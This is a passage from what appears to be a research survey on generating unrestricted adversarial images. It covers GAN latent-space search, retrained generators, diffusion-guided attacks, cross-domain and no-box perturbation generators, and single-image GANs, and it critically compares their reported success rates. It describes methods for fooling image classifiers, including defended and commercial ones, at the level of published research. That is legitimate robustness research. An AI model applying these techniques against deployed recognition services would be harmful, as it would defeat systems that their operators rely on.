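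The classifiers attacked in the main test had been trained on PGD examples to make them robust. Song and colleagues made 100 images for every pair of source and target classes, or 9,000 for each digit dataset and 200 for the faces. Five online workers labelled each image or marked it as not legitimate, and an image counted as a success if the majority chose the source class.

| Target classifier | PGD, any wrong label | Latent search | Latent search with noise |
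|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The PGD column measures something different from the other two. PGD perturbs a fixed set of images within a size limit, and its rate is the share that the classifier then mislabels. The latent search repeats until it fools the target classifier, so all its finished images are mislabeled. Its rate is the share of them that people accept as the source class.

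Song and colleagues also attacked two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, which come with a proof that small perturbations cannot change the label of a given share of images. For perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel, the proofs cap the success rate at 35.0% for the first classifier and 5.8% for the second. People accepted 86.6% of the 10,000 images generated for the first classifier and 88.8% of the 10,000 generated for the second. These results don't contradict the proofs, which cover only images close to a known one.

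PGD can reach similar rates if it is allowed larger perturbations, but its images are then easier to spot than the generated ones. When workers saw an adversarial image beside a real one, they picked out PGD's images 92.9% and 87.6% of the time for the two classifiers, compared with 76.8% and 78.2% for the generated images. Guessing would give 50%, so workers still detected the generated digits at well above chance.

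### When the generator is wrong

Suppose the generator is asked for a 4 and draws one with a nearly closed top, and the target classifier labels it a 9. The search counts this as a success, but if people also see a 9, the classifier is right and the generator has drawn the wrong digit. The search makes such cases more likely than chance would, because drawing something like a 9 is an obvious way to get the label 9.

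Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect the classifier to be at fault more often than the generator. A generator turns a short list of numbers into a long one, and a classifier does the reverse. For random linear maps, they prove a bound on how far a small change in the inputs can move the average output, and this bound is lower with few inputs and many outputs. Small changes in $z$ should therefore alter the picture less easily than small changes in the picture alter the label. But the proof assumes independent random weights, which trained networks don't have, and they acknowledge that they have not proved the extension to non-linear functions.

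The votes also show that the argument can fail. For the digit 1, people accepted only 48.3% and 57.3% of the images made against the two certified classifiers, while every other digit scored above 80%. A 1 is little more than a single stroke, so perhaps it can be changed in only a few ways and still be a 1.

Human votes address the objection most directly. On real MNIST digits, the workers' majority matched the true label 99.6% of the time, so the procedure is reliable for clear images. It is less informative about borderline images, because three of the five workers are enough to accept an image even if the other two read it differently. All five agreed on only about 40% to 55% of the adversarial images, depending on the dataset. Voting also happens after the search, so it can discard bad images but not steer the search away from them. It works only when people can easily name the class.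 Song and colleagues chose other datasets over CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, partly because the labels in those two are more ambiguous.

A second classifier is cheaper and can guide the search through the third loss term. Song and colleagues hypothesise that its mistakes are mostly unrelated to the target's, but it is still a neural network trained on similar images and can be fooled too. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) point out in *AT-GAN* that its agreement with the intended label does not guarantee a realistic image. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) add in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* that forcing two classifiers to disagree lowers image quality.

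It is unclear how much the second classifier helped. Song and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to zero in every MNIST attack, so the classifier had no effect on those searches. They used it on SVHN and CelebA but did not run the same attacks without it for comparison.

Song and colleagues also tested the MNIST images that people had accepted on networks the search had not targeted. A network with the target's architecture but ordinary training classified 95.1% of the noise-free images correctly, and an ordinary ResNet classified 92.7% correctly. This is some further evidence that most of the images were not ambiguous, since the other networks should otherwise have made many more mistakes. It also means that the attack transfers poorly. The highest error rate on another network was 22.9%, or 37.0% with added noise.

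### Searching near a real image

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, had already searched a GAN's latent space, but from a real image and without gradients. They trained a GAN on unlabelled images and then an inverter $I$, a network that maps an image to a latent vector. The inverter's loss compares each real image $x$ with its reconstruction $G(I(x))$, and each random vector $z$ with the recovered vector $I(G(z))$. The adversarial example for $x$ is then

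$$x^* = G(z^*), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z} \|\tilde z - I(x)\| \;\;\text{such that}\;\; f(G(\tilde z)) \neq f(x)$$

The simpler of the two search algorithms tests 5,000 random vectors close to $I(x)$. If none of them changes the label, it widens the range by 0.01 and tries again. It needs only the labels the target classifier outputs, so it also works on classifiers without gradients, such as random forests.

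On 100 MNIST test images, the average distance to a successful vector was 1.24 for a random forest with 90.45% accuracy and 1.61 for LeNet, a small neural network with 98.71% accuracy. Zhao and colleagues also found that more accurate classifiers needed larger changes in a test of 80 classifiers. The simple search would need about 800,000 queries to reach a distance of 1.61. The second algorithm, which starts with a wide range and then narrows it, is about four times faster.

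The ambiguity objection applies here too. An attack succeeds if the classifier labels the new image differently from the original, even if the image really has changed class. Zhao and colleagues assume that small latent changes preserve the class, and they acknowledge that large ones sometimes don't. In their attack on a classifier of churches and towers, the search changed the label from "church" to "tower" by sharpening roofs, narrowing buildings and, in some cases, turning a tree into a tower. A person might well agree with the new label, especially as the classifier was right on only 71.3% of test images.

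In their human study, they made two adversarial versions of each of 20 digits and collected 13 responses per question. Respondents judged 88% of the images made against the random forest to look handwritten, and 71% of those made against LeNet. These results don't show whether the images still depict the original digits, since an image that has turned into a different digit can also look handwritten.

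### Retraining the generator

Searching takes time for every image. An attacker can instead change the generator's weights once, so that ordinary random vectors produce adversarial images. (Optimising a generator's weights to make one particular image is a different method.)

In *Generating Adversarial Examples With Conditional Generative Adversarial Net*, Yu, Song and Lu (2019) added a fooling loss to a class-conditional GAN that they had already trained normally. To keep the pictures recognisable, they ran one step of normal GAN training at regular intervals. On Fashion-MNIST, the method worked well for classes with similar outlines, such as pullover and coat, where a wrong label is hardest to tell from a right one. It worked poorly for trousers and sneakers.

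AT-GAN separates the two stages more strictly. Wang and colleagues first train a class-conditional GAN on real images and keep its generator, $G_0$, fixed. They then make a copy, $G_a$, and retrain it with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[H(f(G_a(z,y)),\, y_t)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[\|G_0(z,y) + \rho - G_a(z,y)\|_2\big]$$

$H$ is the cross-entropy towards the wrong label $y_t$, and $\rho$ is a small amount of random noise. For every latent vector, the copy must produce nearly the same picture as the original generator, but one that the target mislabels. The second stage uses no discriminator and no real images, but it brings back a distance penalty, now between two generated pictures.

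Wang and colleagues tested AT-GAN on four MNIST networks trained on PGD examples. Its success rates were 90.0% to 99.7%, compared with 44.5% to 87.8% for Song and colleagues' search and 5.9% to 81.1% for PGD. On three CelebA networks with the same kind of training, AT-GAN reached 97.8% to 99.6%. AT-GAN made 1,000 images in 0.2 seconds, while the search took at least two and a half minutes. Images made to fool one undefended MNIST network also fooled a second 65.3% of the time, but only 17.2% if the second had been trained on PGD examples.

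Wang and colleagues give weaker evidence than Song and colleagues that their images are legitimate. They show sample pictures, a few of which they mark as unrealistic, and plots in which the images cluster by class much as real ones do, but neither establishes which class people would assign to a particular image. They also prove that the new generator's distribution approaches the original's as the distance between the two generators' pictures shrinks to zero. In that limit, however, the new generator makes the same pictures as the original, and the target should classify most of those correctly.

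### Changing style and detail with StyleGAN

Poursaeed and colleagues (2019) attacked classifiers through StyleGAN, a generator for high-resolution photographs. Its style variables control larger features, such as the camera angle and furniture in a bedroom, and its noise variables control fine detail. The attacker starts with a generated picture and changes either or both sets of variables in small signed gradient steps towards a wrong label, which amounts to repeating FGSM on the generator's internal inputs instead of on pixels. Untargeted attacks on LSUN, a dataset of scenes and objects, took an average of 3.7 steps with noise variables and 6.8 with style variables.

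In the human test, three workers judged each of 4,800 adversarial images, half made by each method. The majority vote matched the intended label for 99.2% of the images (99.7% of the noise-based ones and 98.7% of the style-based ones). In a second test, workers judged 74.3% of the noise-based images and 70.8% of the style-based images to be real photographs. They judged 74.7% of unaltered StyleGAN images to be real, so the attack made the images only slightly less convincing.

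This is the strongest evidence in these studies that people still see the intended class, but it doesn't show that StyleGAN would keep the class recognisable against harder targets. The classifiers in this test had no defences, and the search stopped as soon as the label changed, so the pictures stayed close to their starting points. Song and colleagues attacked robust classifiers, which require a search to go further. Scenes such as bedrooms and churches are also less likely than digits to turn into one another by accident.

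Poursaeed and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from retraining about whether such images are labelled correctly. Adding their images to a classifier's training data raised its accuracy on normal LSUN images from 88.9% to 89.5%. Training on images from Song and colleagues' method lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points on that method's three datasets. Wrongly labelled images could cause such a drop, but training on correctly labelled adversarial examples often does too.

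### Black-box search with few queries

Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, reduced the number of queries with a method they call Latent-HSJA. The attacker sees only the target's top label and has two photographs, a source face to imitate and a face that the target already assigns to the desired class. The attack has three steps:

1. An encoder converts both photographs into latent vectors of StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN.
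2. The search starts at the vector of the face with the desired label, so the first image already has that label.
3. HopSkipJumpAttack, an existing method that estimates the direction of the decision boundary from labels alone, moves the vector towards the source face without letting the label change.

Every image along the way has the desired label, so the success rate is 100% by construction, and the important measure is how closely the final image resembles the source. Na and colleagues tested 100 images on a network that recognises 307 people. They measured the difference between source and final images with LPIPS, which compares images by their features in a neural network and is lower for more similar images.

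| Queries | HopSkipJumpAttack on pixels | Latent-HSJA |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.313 | 0.164 |
| 5,000 | 0.132 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| 20,000 | 0.029 | 0.049 |

The latent search does better with few queries, but the pixel search overtakes it by 20,000 queries. The comparison also favours the latent search, because its images are measured against StyleGAN2's reconstruction of the source face, so the encoder's errors are not counted. In five runs against a commercial service that recognises more than 10,000 celebrities, the average LPIPS was 0.125 after about 20,000 queries each. At the price Na and colleagues give, a run costs about $20.

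A latent vector between two faces may produce a face that resembles both people, so the label may be partly correct. Na and colleagues found that an image was sometimes unsuitable even when its vector was close to the source's. They also sampled 80,000 random StyleGAN faces, which together received the labels of 305 of the 307 people. They do not count these as adversarial examples, because such a face may really look like the person named.

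### The images behind the generator

Generators that work from noise still need training images. Song and colleagues trained their GANs on every available image, including the test sets: 70,000 labelled digits for MNIST, about 630,000 for SVHN and more than 200,000 faces for CelebA. They assume that an attacker can get large numbers of images. AT-GAN's first stage also needs a full labelled set. Zhao and colleagues don't need labels, but their MNIST generator was trained on 60,000 digits.

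With a pretrained StyleGAN, the attacker doesn't have to collect training images, but the attack is limited to the kinds of images the generator can produce. A face generator, for example, doesn't help against a traffic sign classifier. If no suitable generator exists, the attacker still has to collect images.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs for generating whole images that fool classifiers, because a single pretrained model can draw almost any class from a text prompt. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it makes a new image by starting from random noise and cleaning it up over many steps. The attacker can intervene at each step. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is an advantage over GANs, whose image quality often suffers when an attacker interferes with generation.

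In AdvDiff, an early method of this kind, the direction of each step combines three gradients:

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p(x_t) + \omega\, \nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t) + s\, \nabla_{x_t} \log p(\tilde y \mid x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image at step $t$. The first gradient makes it more like a real image and the second more like the intended class $y$. The third comes from the target classifier and pushes it towards the wrong label $\tilde y$. The numbers $\omega$ and $s$ set the strength of the last two. The diffusion model needs no retraining, but the attacker needs the classifier's gradients.

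Collins and colleagues found that this often produces a normal generated picture plus a nearly invisible perturbation. Although the picture is generated from noise, it exploits the same weakness as PGD. Their method, NatADiff, is designed instead to imitate the mistakes that classifiers make on unaltered photographs, often because of misleading context. For example, one classifier labelled a school bus beside snowbanks as a snowplough.

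NatADiff averages the target classifier's output over several transformed copies of the image, which weakens the effect of fine perturbations. It also steers the diffusion model partly towards a prompt that names both classes, such as "banana and burger" when the goal is a burger that the classifier labels as a banana. Collins and colleagues generated 2,000 images per test with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the gradients of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and ran them through nine classifiers. The attack success rates count any wrong label as a success.

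| Images | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | ViT-H | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 5.3% | 2.9% | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| PGD | 99.4% | 5.2% | 10.5% | 17.6% |
| AdvDiff guidance, random target | 99.6% | 32.1% | 25.8% | 39.0% |
| NatADiff, random target | 96.9% | 56.5% | 36.8% | 56.8% |
| NatADiff, similar target | 99.3% | 72.1% | 45.3% | 68.2% |

NatADiff transfers much better than the other attacks, but part of its advantage over PGD may not come from the attack. If AdvDiff's guidance amounts to a faint perturbation, it should transfer about as badly as PGD, yet ResNet-152 mislabels 32.1% of AdvDiff's images. Many of these are probably poorly generated or hard to classify even without the attack. Unaltered photographs are therefore too easy a baseline for generated images.

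The ambiguity objection is also harder to dismiss here, because NatADiff mixes in features of the wrong class by design. As Collins and colleagues increased the weight of the two-class prompt from 0 to 0.5, the average success rate rose from 52.1% to 69.5%. At high weights, however, some pictures contained both objects and others only the wrong one, so reasonable answers counted as errors. Collins and colleagues chose a weight of 0.2 after inspecting images by eye. When the target class is similar to the true one, the two may be closely related dog breeds that few people could tell apart.

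NatADiff's main drawback is its speed. Each image takes about 103 seconds on a high-end graphics card, or nearly 29 hours for 1,000 images, while AT-GAN generates 1,000 small images of digits in 0.2 seconds.

Other recent work varies how the classifier influences the picture. *VENOM* (2025) reports that earlier diffusion attacks often gave distorted results when they started from pure noise, and adds momentum to the adversarial guidance to steady it. *ScoreAdv* (2025) adds a perturbation based on the target classifier's gradient after each denoising step. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, describes a method that protects the most important regions of the picture while changing the rest. The method succeeded almost 100% of the time against leading entries on RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers.

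These methods use the target's gradients, but *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) extends guided diffusion to black-box targets. Attackers can also use diffusion models to generate images for querying a classifier they want to copy, and these images don't have to fool a classifier.

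## Training generators on few or unrelated images

The GANs in the previous attacks learned from tens of thousands of images. With only a hundred, GAN training usually breaks down. An attacker with few images, or with images of the wrong kind, has to fix the training or use a method that doesn't depend on it.

### Why a GAN fails on a small set

If there are only a few real images, the discriminator can memorise them. It then gives high scores to those images and low scores to everything else, including realistic new images. Making a generated image more realistic no longer raises its score, so the generator's gradients stop being useful. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) describes how the generator may then copy its training images, collapse, or stop improving.

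To measure memorisation, one can keep some real images out of training and compare the discriminator's average scores on three groups of images:

$$r = \frac{D_{\text{train}} - D_{\text{held-out}}}{D_{\text{train}} - D_{\text{generated}}}$$

If the discriminator's average scores are 2.0 for training images, 1.8 for held-out images and −2.0 for generated images, then $r$ is 0.05, and the discriminator has learned something general about real images. If the averages later become 3.0, −2.5 and −3.0, $r$ is 0.92, and the discriminator scores held-out images almost as low as generated ones.

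### Augmentation, transfer and regularisation

The usual way to enlarge a small dataset is augmentation, which adds shifted, recoloured or otherwise altered copies of the images. But if only a GAN's real images are augmented, the generator learns to produce altered images too. Two methods from 2020, ADA and DiffAugment, avoid this by altering both real and generated images before they reach the discriminator. The alterations must be differentiable so that gradients can flow back through them to the generator. ADA also adjusts how often it alters images according to how much the discriminator is overfitting.

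Some alterations still leak into the generator's output. If the augmentation rotates every image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees with equal probability, the discriminator cannot tell whether a face was upright or upside down before the rotation, so the generator can produce either.

De Mitri and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on different numbers of images of faces and scenes. The table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance between generated and real images, where lower is better.

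| Training images | No augmentation | ADA | DiffAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 faces | 207.9 | 37.7 | 53.8 |
| 1,127 faces | 184.0 | 16.7 | 42.8 |
| 19,451 faces | 18.4 | 12.2 | 11.4 |
| 120 scenes | 274.1 | 234.0 | 250.9 |
| 1,200 scenes | 90.6 | 59.8 | 62.9 |
| 14,735 scenes | 21.1 | 16.1 | 16.2 |

Training with ADA on 1,127 faces gave a better score than training without augmentation on 19,451. Scenes improved much less, probably because their layouts vary more than those of faces. The scores can also be misleadingly good, since ADA's output with 119 faces still collapsed into near-identical pictures. Augmentation can also make results worse. For BigGAN, another large image generator, DiffAugment raised the distance from 279.0 to 390.6 with 119 faces, although it lowered the distance from 220.3 to 130.7 with 1,127.

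Transfer starts with a GAN trained on a large dataset and adapts it to a small one. One method, FS-GAN, uses singular value decomposition to split each layer's weights into directions and strengths, then trains only the strengths, which makes it harder for the GAN to memorise the training images. According to a study that De Mitri and colleagues summarise, some adapted GANs keep the variety of the original dataset but match the new one poorly, while others match it well but lose variety.

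Regularisation restricts the discriminator directly. Spectral normalisation rescales its weights, and another design makes it reconstruct images from its own features so it can't rely on a few memorised details. De Mitri and colleagues' benchmark covers only augmentation, so it doesn't show whether transfer or regularisation would work better. Some GANs learn from a single image by treating its patches as the training set.

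### What an attacker can do without

An ordinary GAN should reproduce the full variety of its training images, but an attacker needs only some images that the target classifier gets wrong. For attackers who generate whole images, a lack of variety therefore matters less than poor quality. This favours transfer from a pretrained GAN, which can already produce convincing images.

Generators that perturb an existing image can avoid the problem by doing without a discriminator, as Han and colleagues' generator showed. This removes the need for discriminator augmentation or regularisation. The fooling loss comes from a classifier whose weights are frozen, so it can't memorise the attacker's images. The generator can still overfit by learning perturbations that work only on its training images.

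### Paintings, comics and chest X-rays

In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) trained perturbation generators on unrelated images (about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comic-book images or 10,000 chest X-rays) and tested them on ImageNet photographs. They call the frozen classifier that guides the training a "discriminator", but it never learns to tell real images from generated ones. The generator outputs a whole image, and a final step limits how far each pixel can differ from the original.

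The training uses a relativistic loss, which compares the classifier's response to the perturbed image with its response to the clean one. If $a$ and $a'$ are the logits for the clean and perturbed images, the generator maximises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{a'_y - a_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k - a_k}}$$

Ordinary cross-entropy has the same form but uses only $a'$. The label $y$ can be the classifier's prediction for the clean image, so the attacker doesn't need labelled data.

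The two losses differ most at the start of training, when the generator has not yet changed the image. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a clean image logits of 8, 2 and 1. It assigns the first class a probability of 99.7%, so the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to that class's logit is only about 0.003 in size. The relativistic loss uses the differences between the adversarial and clean logits, which are all zero at this point. Each class therefore gets a probability of one third, and the gradient is 0.67 in size. This gives the generator a large gradient even on images that the classifier labels with high confidence.

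Naseer and colleagues also argue that the generator learns something from this comparison that doesn't depend on the kind of image. Their test of the loss only partly supports this. For a generator trained on paintings against ResNet-152, the relativistic loss raised the fooling rate, the share of images whose label changes, from 79.2% to 87.0% on VGG-16 and from 66.5% to 75.2% on DenseNet-121. But with the ordinary loss, a generator trained on paintings already fooled both classifiers on most photographs.

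The next table shows how often each generator fooled VGG-19 on ImageNet photographs when no pixel could change by more than 10 of the 255 brightness steps. Random noise of the same size changed the label 23.6% of the time.

| Training images | Trained against VGG-16 | Trained against ResNet-152 | Trained against a chest X-ray classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 99.4% | 93.3% | not tested |
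| Comics | 99.6% | 88.8% | 48.5% |
| Paintings | 99.0% | 85.9% | 47.1% |
| Chest X-rays | not tested | not tested | 40.8% |

Replacing photographs with paintings or comics made little difference here. The largest drop from this change was 12 points, for a generator trained against VGG-19 and tested on ResNet-152. Replacing the ImageNet classifier with one that diagnoses pneumonia caused a much larger drop. Training on X-rays gave the worst results, even though they matched that classifier's training data. The X-rays were also the smallest set and contain little texture, so the experiment can't separate the effects of size and texture.

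The fooling rates near 99% all come from generators trained against ImageNet classifiers. The X-ray generator reached 88.1% on VGG-19, but only with changes of up to 32 steps, and random noise alone reached 61.1% at that limit.

A generator trained on unrelated images, in this case comics, also fooled a known classifier, VGG-16, 99.8% of the time. With the same limit of 10 steps, Poursaeed and colleagues' image-dependent generator fooled it 80.8% of the time, even though it was trained on ImageNet itself.

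Targeted attacks may still need some relevant images. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) describes a generator trained on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, though paintings could replace them. The generator also uses 1,300 images of each target class, because it learns to make the classifier's output for perturbed images resemble its output for images of that class.

### Newer cross-domain generators

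Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, tested the opposite mismatch. They trained generators with ImageNet photographs and VGG-16, then attacked classifiers that distinguished species of birds or models of cars and aircraft. The nine target classifiers averaged 90.8% accuracy on clean images. Perturbations of up to 10 steps reduced this as follows.

| Generator | Part of VGG-16 that it disrupts | Average accuracy of targets |
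|---|---|---|
| Poursaeed and colleagues | Final output | 69.8% |
| Naseer and colleagues | Final output | 70.7% |
| LTP | One middle layer | 50.1% |
| NAT, one generator | One channel of that layer | 40.9% |
| NAT, best of ten generators | Ten channels, one at a time | 18.0% |

The relativistic loss gave no advantage in this test. Attacking a middle layer worked much better, perhaps because the final output is tied to ImageNet's classes, while middle layers respond to textures and shapes that also occur in other datasets. The last row uses a more lenient test, which counts an attack as successful if any of ten perturbed images fools the target. This takes ten queries.

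Nakka and Alahi designed NAT after noticing that LTP added almost the same circular texture to every image. Of the layer's 512 channels, the texture strongly affected a few and left 83% largely unchanged. They therefore trained a separate generator for each channel on about 3% of ImageNet, then trained the 40 most promising ones on the full set.

The repeated texture is close to a universal perturbation, like the soccer-ball pattern from Baluja and Fischer's generator. This suggests why unrelated images can be enough for training. Such a pattern depends mainly on the classifier's weaknesses, so the training images only need to provide varied backgrounds.

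Success still depends heavily on the type of target network. In a benchmark with a limit of 16 steps, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, measured success rates of 95.9% to 99.2% for Naseer and colleagues' method on VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. These convolutional networks build up an image's features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The rate was 38.3% on ViT, a vision transformer, which compares distant patches of an image directly. LTP reached 53.5% on ViT, and dSVA 56.3%.

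dSVA trains its generator against transformers that learned their features without labels. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025), which introduced it, reports that its combined version was the strongest attack overall across seven other datasets, including house numbers, birds and cars. The network that guides a generator therefore doesn't have to be a classifier, although it does have to have learned useful features from somewhere.

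### Twenty images and no queries

All of these generators rely on a network trained on a large dataset. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) considers a "no-box" setting, in which the attacker has no pretrained model and can't query the target. The attacker has at most 20 images from the target's problem domain, including the image to be attacked.

An ordinary classifier trained on 20 images memorises them, and attacks made on it hardly transfer. Li and colleagues instead trained an auto-encoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of features and then produces an image from them. If it only has to reproduce its input, its features need not distinguish one class from another. They tried three harder tasks:

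- restoring a rotated image to its upright position
- reassembling an image cut into four shuffled tiles
- producing the same chosen picture, called a prototype, for every image of a class

For example, if the two classes are owls and buses, the third task requires the network to turn every owl into one particular owl picture and every bus into one particular bus picture. It can do this only by telling owls from buses. A version with 20 decoders learns 20 pairs of prototypes at once.

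To attack an image $x$, Li and colleagues maximise a loss that compares the network's output with the prototypes $p_j$ of both classes:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{-\lambda d(x,\, p_{\text{own}})}}{\sum_j e^{-\lambda d(x,\, p_j)}}$$

Here $d(x, p)$ measures the distance between the network's output for $x$ and the prototype $p$, and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor. The attack moves the output away from the prototype of the image's own class and towards the other prototype. It runs 200 steps of iterative FGSM, then 100 steps that push the network's internal features further in the direction already found. The attack has no generator, so each image needs its own optimisation, and each small set of images needs its own substitute.

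Li and colleagues tested the perturbed images on eight ImageNet classifiers, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, or about 26 brightness steps. Lower accuracy means a more successful attack.

| Substitute | Training images | Average accuracy of targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 20 | 81.3% |
| Plain auto-encoder | 20 | 57.8% |
| Shuffled tiles | 20 | 46.0% |
| Rotation | 20 | 45.4% |
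| Prototypes, one decoder | 20 | 33.9% |
| Prototypes, 20 decoders | 20 | 31.3% |
| Pretrained ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 36.3% |

The best small substitute did better than the pretrained ResNet-50 on seven of the eight targets. This comparison probably overstates the small substitute's advantage, because the ResNet-50 attack used only iterative FGSM, without the extra steps on internal features.

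The large perturbations also help. With a perturbation limit of 0.1, substitutes trained on 10 face images reduced the accuracy of a commercial celebrity-recognition service from 100% to 15.4%, compared with 14.3% for a model pretrained on millions of faces. With a limit of 0.08, the figures were 33.7% and 21.9%, so pretraining had a larger advantage. More images improved the prototype method on ImageNet, but Li and colleagues report that the attack still worked reasonably well with 10 images, or even two.

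### A generator without a named target

*Generating adversarial examples without specifying a target model* (Yang et al., 2021) introduces AWTM, which, by contrast, needs the target's whole training set but no access to the target. AWTM trains a generator and discriminator much like AdvGAN's, but replaces the fixed target with a classifier that switches at random during training between two versions of its convolutional part and two of its final layers. The generator therefore has to find changes that fool several related networks.

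The changeable classifier is in effect a set of substitutes, and success still depends on transfer, although Yang and colleagues describe their method as an attack without a target model. One batch of images fooled three MNIST networks 81.8%, 77.8% and 38.5% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 88.0%, 75.2% and 76.4%.

These rates were higher than AdvGAN's rates for transfer between different networks in all six MNIST comparisons and five of six on CIFAR-10. But transferred FGSM examples did better than AWTM in all six CIFAR-10 comparisons, with rates of 86.0% to 90.3%. The comparison doesn't hold perturbation size equal, so it doesn't show which method is stronger. Still, it gives little reason to think that a generator trained on the target's full dataset transfers better than a simple attack on an ordinary substitute.

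### Number, similarity or the pretrained model

The clearest measurements of how the number of examples affects success come from motion sensors, not images. Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, trained a generator on recordings that the target classifier had not learned from. As the generator's share of the data rose from 10% to 70%, its success rate rose from 54% to 81% against a system that identifies people by their gait. Against two classifiers of everyday activities, its success rate was 95% and 96% with a 10% share and rose only to 98%.

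The task mattered more than the number of recordings. A tenth of the smaller activity dataset is about 1,000 recordings, while a tenth of the gait dataset is about 7,400. The gait result may also overstate the benefit of more data. The test set was fixed at 20%, so giving the generator 70% left only 10% for training the classifier, which may have made the classifier easier to fool.

For images, the pretrained network used alongside the training images had the largest measured effect. With a suitable network, Naseer and colleagues could replace photographs with comics with little loss of effectiveness, but the same comics were about half as effective with a network trained on X-rays. The training images' similarity to the target's data seems to matter more when there is no such network. Li and colleagues used 20 images from the target's domain, including the picture under attack, and didn't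 test unrelated images.

None of these experiments used images that were both few and unrelated. Naseer and colleagues used at least 10,000 unrelated images, while Li and colleagues used a small number of closely related ones. An attacker with 20 paintings and a public ImageNet classifier might do well, since the generator seems to need little from its images, but these results don't establish how few images would be enough.

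## One-shot synthesis from a single reference image

An attacker who wants to alter one particular image can fit a new generator to that image alone, with no training set, because the generator doesn't need to work on other images. *BOSS* (Alkhouri, Velasquez and Atia, 2021) calls this one-shot synthesis.

Researchers also use "one-shot" in two other ways. It can describe a GAN such as SinGAN or One-Shot GAN, which learns to make variations of a single image and isn't meant to fool a classifier. It can also mean that a trained generator makes each adversarial example in one forward pass, which is why AdvGAN is fast. AT-GAN, which *Attack Assessment and Augmented Identity Recognition for Human Skeleton Data* (2026) applies to skeleton recordings, is another generator of this kind. Such generators may still need thousands of training images.

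### GANs that learn from one image

A discriminator that sees only one image will probably memorise it almost immediately. *SinGAN* (Rott Shaham, Dekel and Michaeli, 2019) avoids this by training on the image's patches. Its discriminators judge patches of 11 by 11 pixels, and a picture of 250 by 250 pixels contains 57,600 overlapping patches of that size.

Small patches capture texture but not the arrangement of a scene, so SinGAN trains a separate GAN at each of several resolutions. At the coarsest, the image's shorter side is only 25 pixels. An 11-pixel patch covers nearly half of it, and the GAN learns the overall layout. Each later generator enlarges the previous picture by about a third and adds detail:

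$$\tilde{x}_n = \tilde{x}_{n+1}^{\uparrow} + \psi_n\big(z_n + \tilde{x}_{n+1}^{\uparrow}\big)$$

Here $\tilde{x}_{n+1}^{\uparrow}$ is the enlarged image from the coarser level, $z_n$ is new random noise, and $\psi_n$ is a small convolutional network. Enlarging a square image from 25 to 250 pixels wide takes eight steps. A second loss trains the model to reproduce the original image from one fixed set of noise inputs.

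Rott Shaham and colleagues tested SinGAN on landscapes. Workers who saw a picture for one second misjudged whether it was real 42.9% of the time, where 50% would mean guessing. The rate fell to 21.5% when they saw the generated picture beside the original. Objects are harder to generate than landscapes. Pictures of a zebra could become unrealistic when generation started at the coarsest level, and a GAN trained on a picture of one dog can't produce other breeds.

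*Learning to Generate Novel Scene Compositions from Single Images and Videos* (Sushko, Gall and Khoreva, 2021) introduced One-Shot GAN, which replaces the series of GANs with a single one and splits its discriminator into two branches. One branch averages the image's features over all positions, so it can assess what the image contains but not where. The other merges the feature channels into one map and assesses the layout. Another loss term rewards the generator for producing different images from different latent vectors.

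In a test on 15 images, One-Shot GAN's pictures differed more from the training image than SinGAN's did (an LPIPS distance of 0.37 versus 0.30) but matched its local features better (0.08 versus 0.13 on a single-image version of the Fréchet Inception Distance). FastGAN, a GAN designed for small datasets, reproduced the training image or its mirror image.

Generating variations of one image no longer requires training. Qiu, Kutulakos and Lindell (2026) report in *Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* that SinGAN takes two hours to train on each image and then generates each picture in 0.04 seconds. Their diffusion model needs no training and takes about 4.5 seconds per picture on the same graphics card. At each step, it replaces every noisy patch with a weighted average of the reference image's patches, giving the most similar ones the most weight.

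Layout remains a weakness of single-image generators. Han, Zhang and Wang (2026) write in *FRPSS* that small errors at a coarse level grow as multi-scale GANs enlarge the image. Single-image diffusion models also misplace large structures, because their designers limit how much of the image the network can use at once.

An attacker could add a fooling loss to a single-image GAN, but this would probably work better for landscapes than for objects. If the generator scrambles a zebra, people may no longer recognise it, and a wrong label then shows little about the classifier.

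### A classifier as the source of object knowledge

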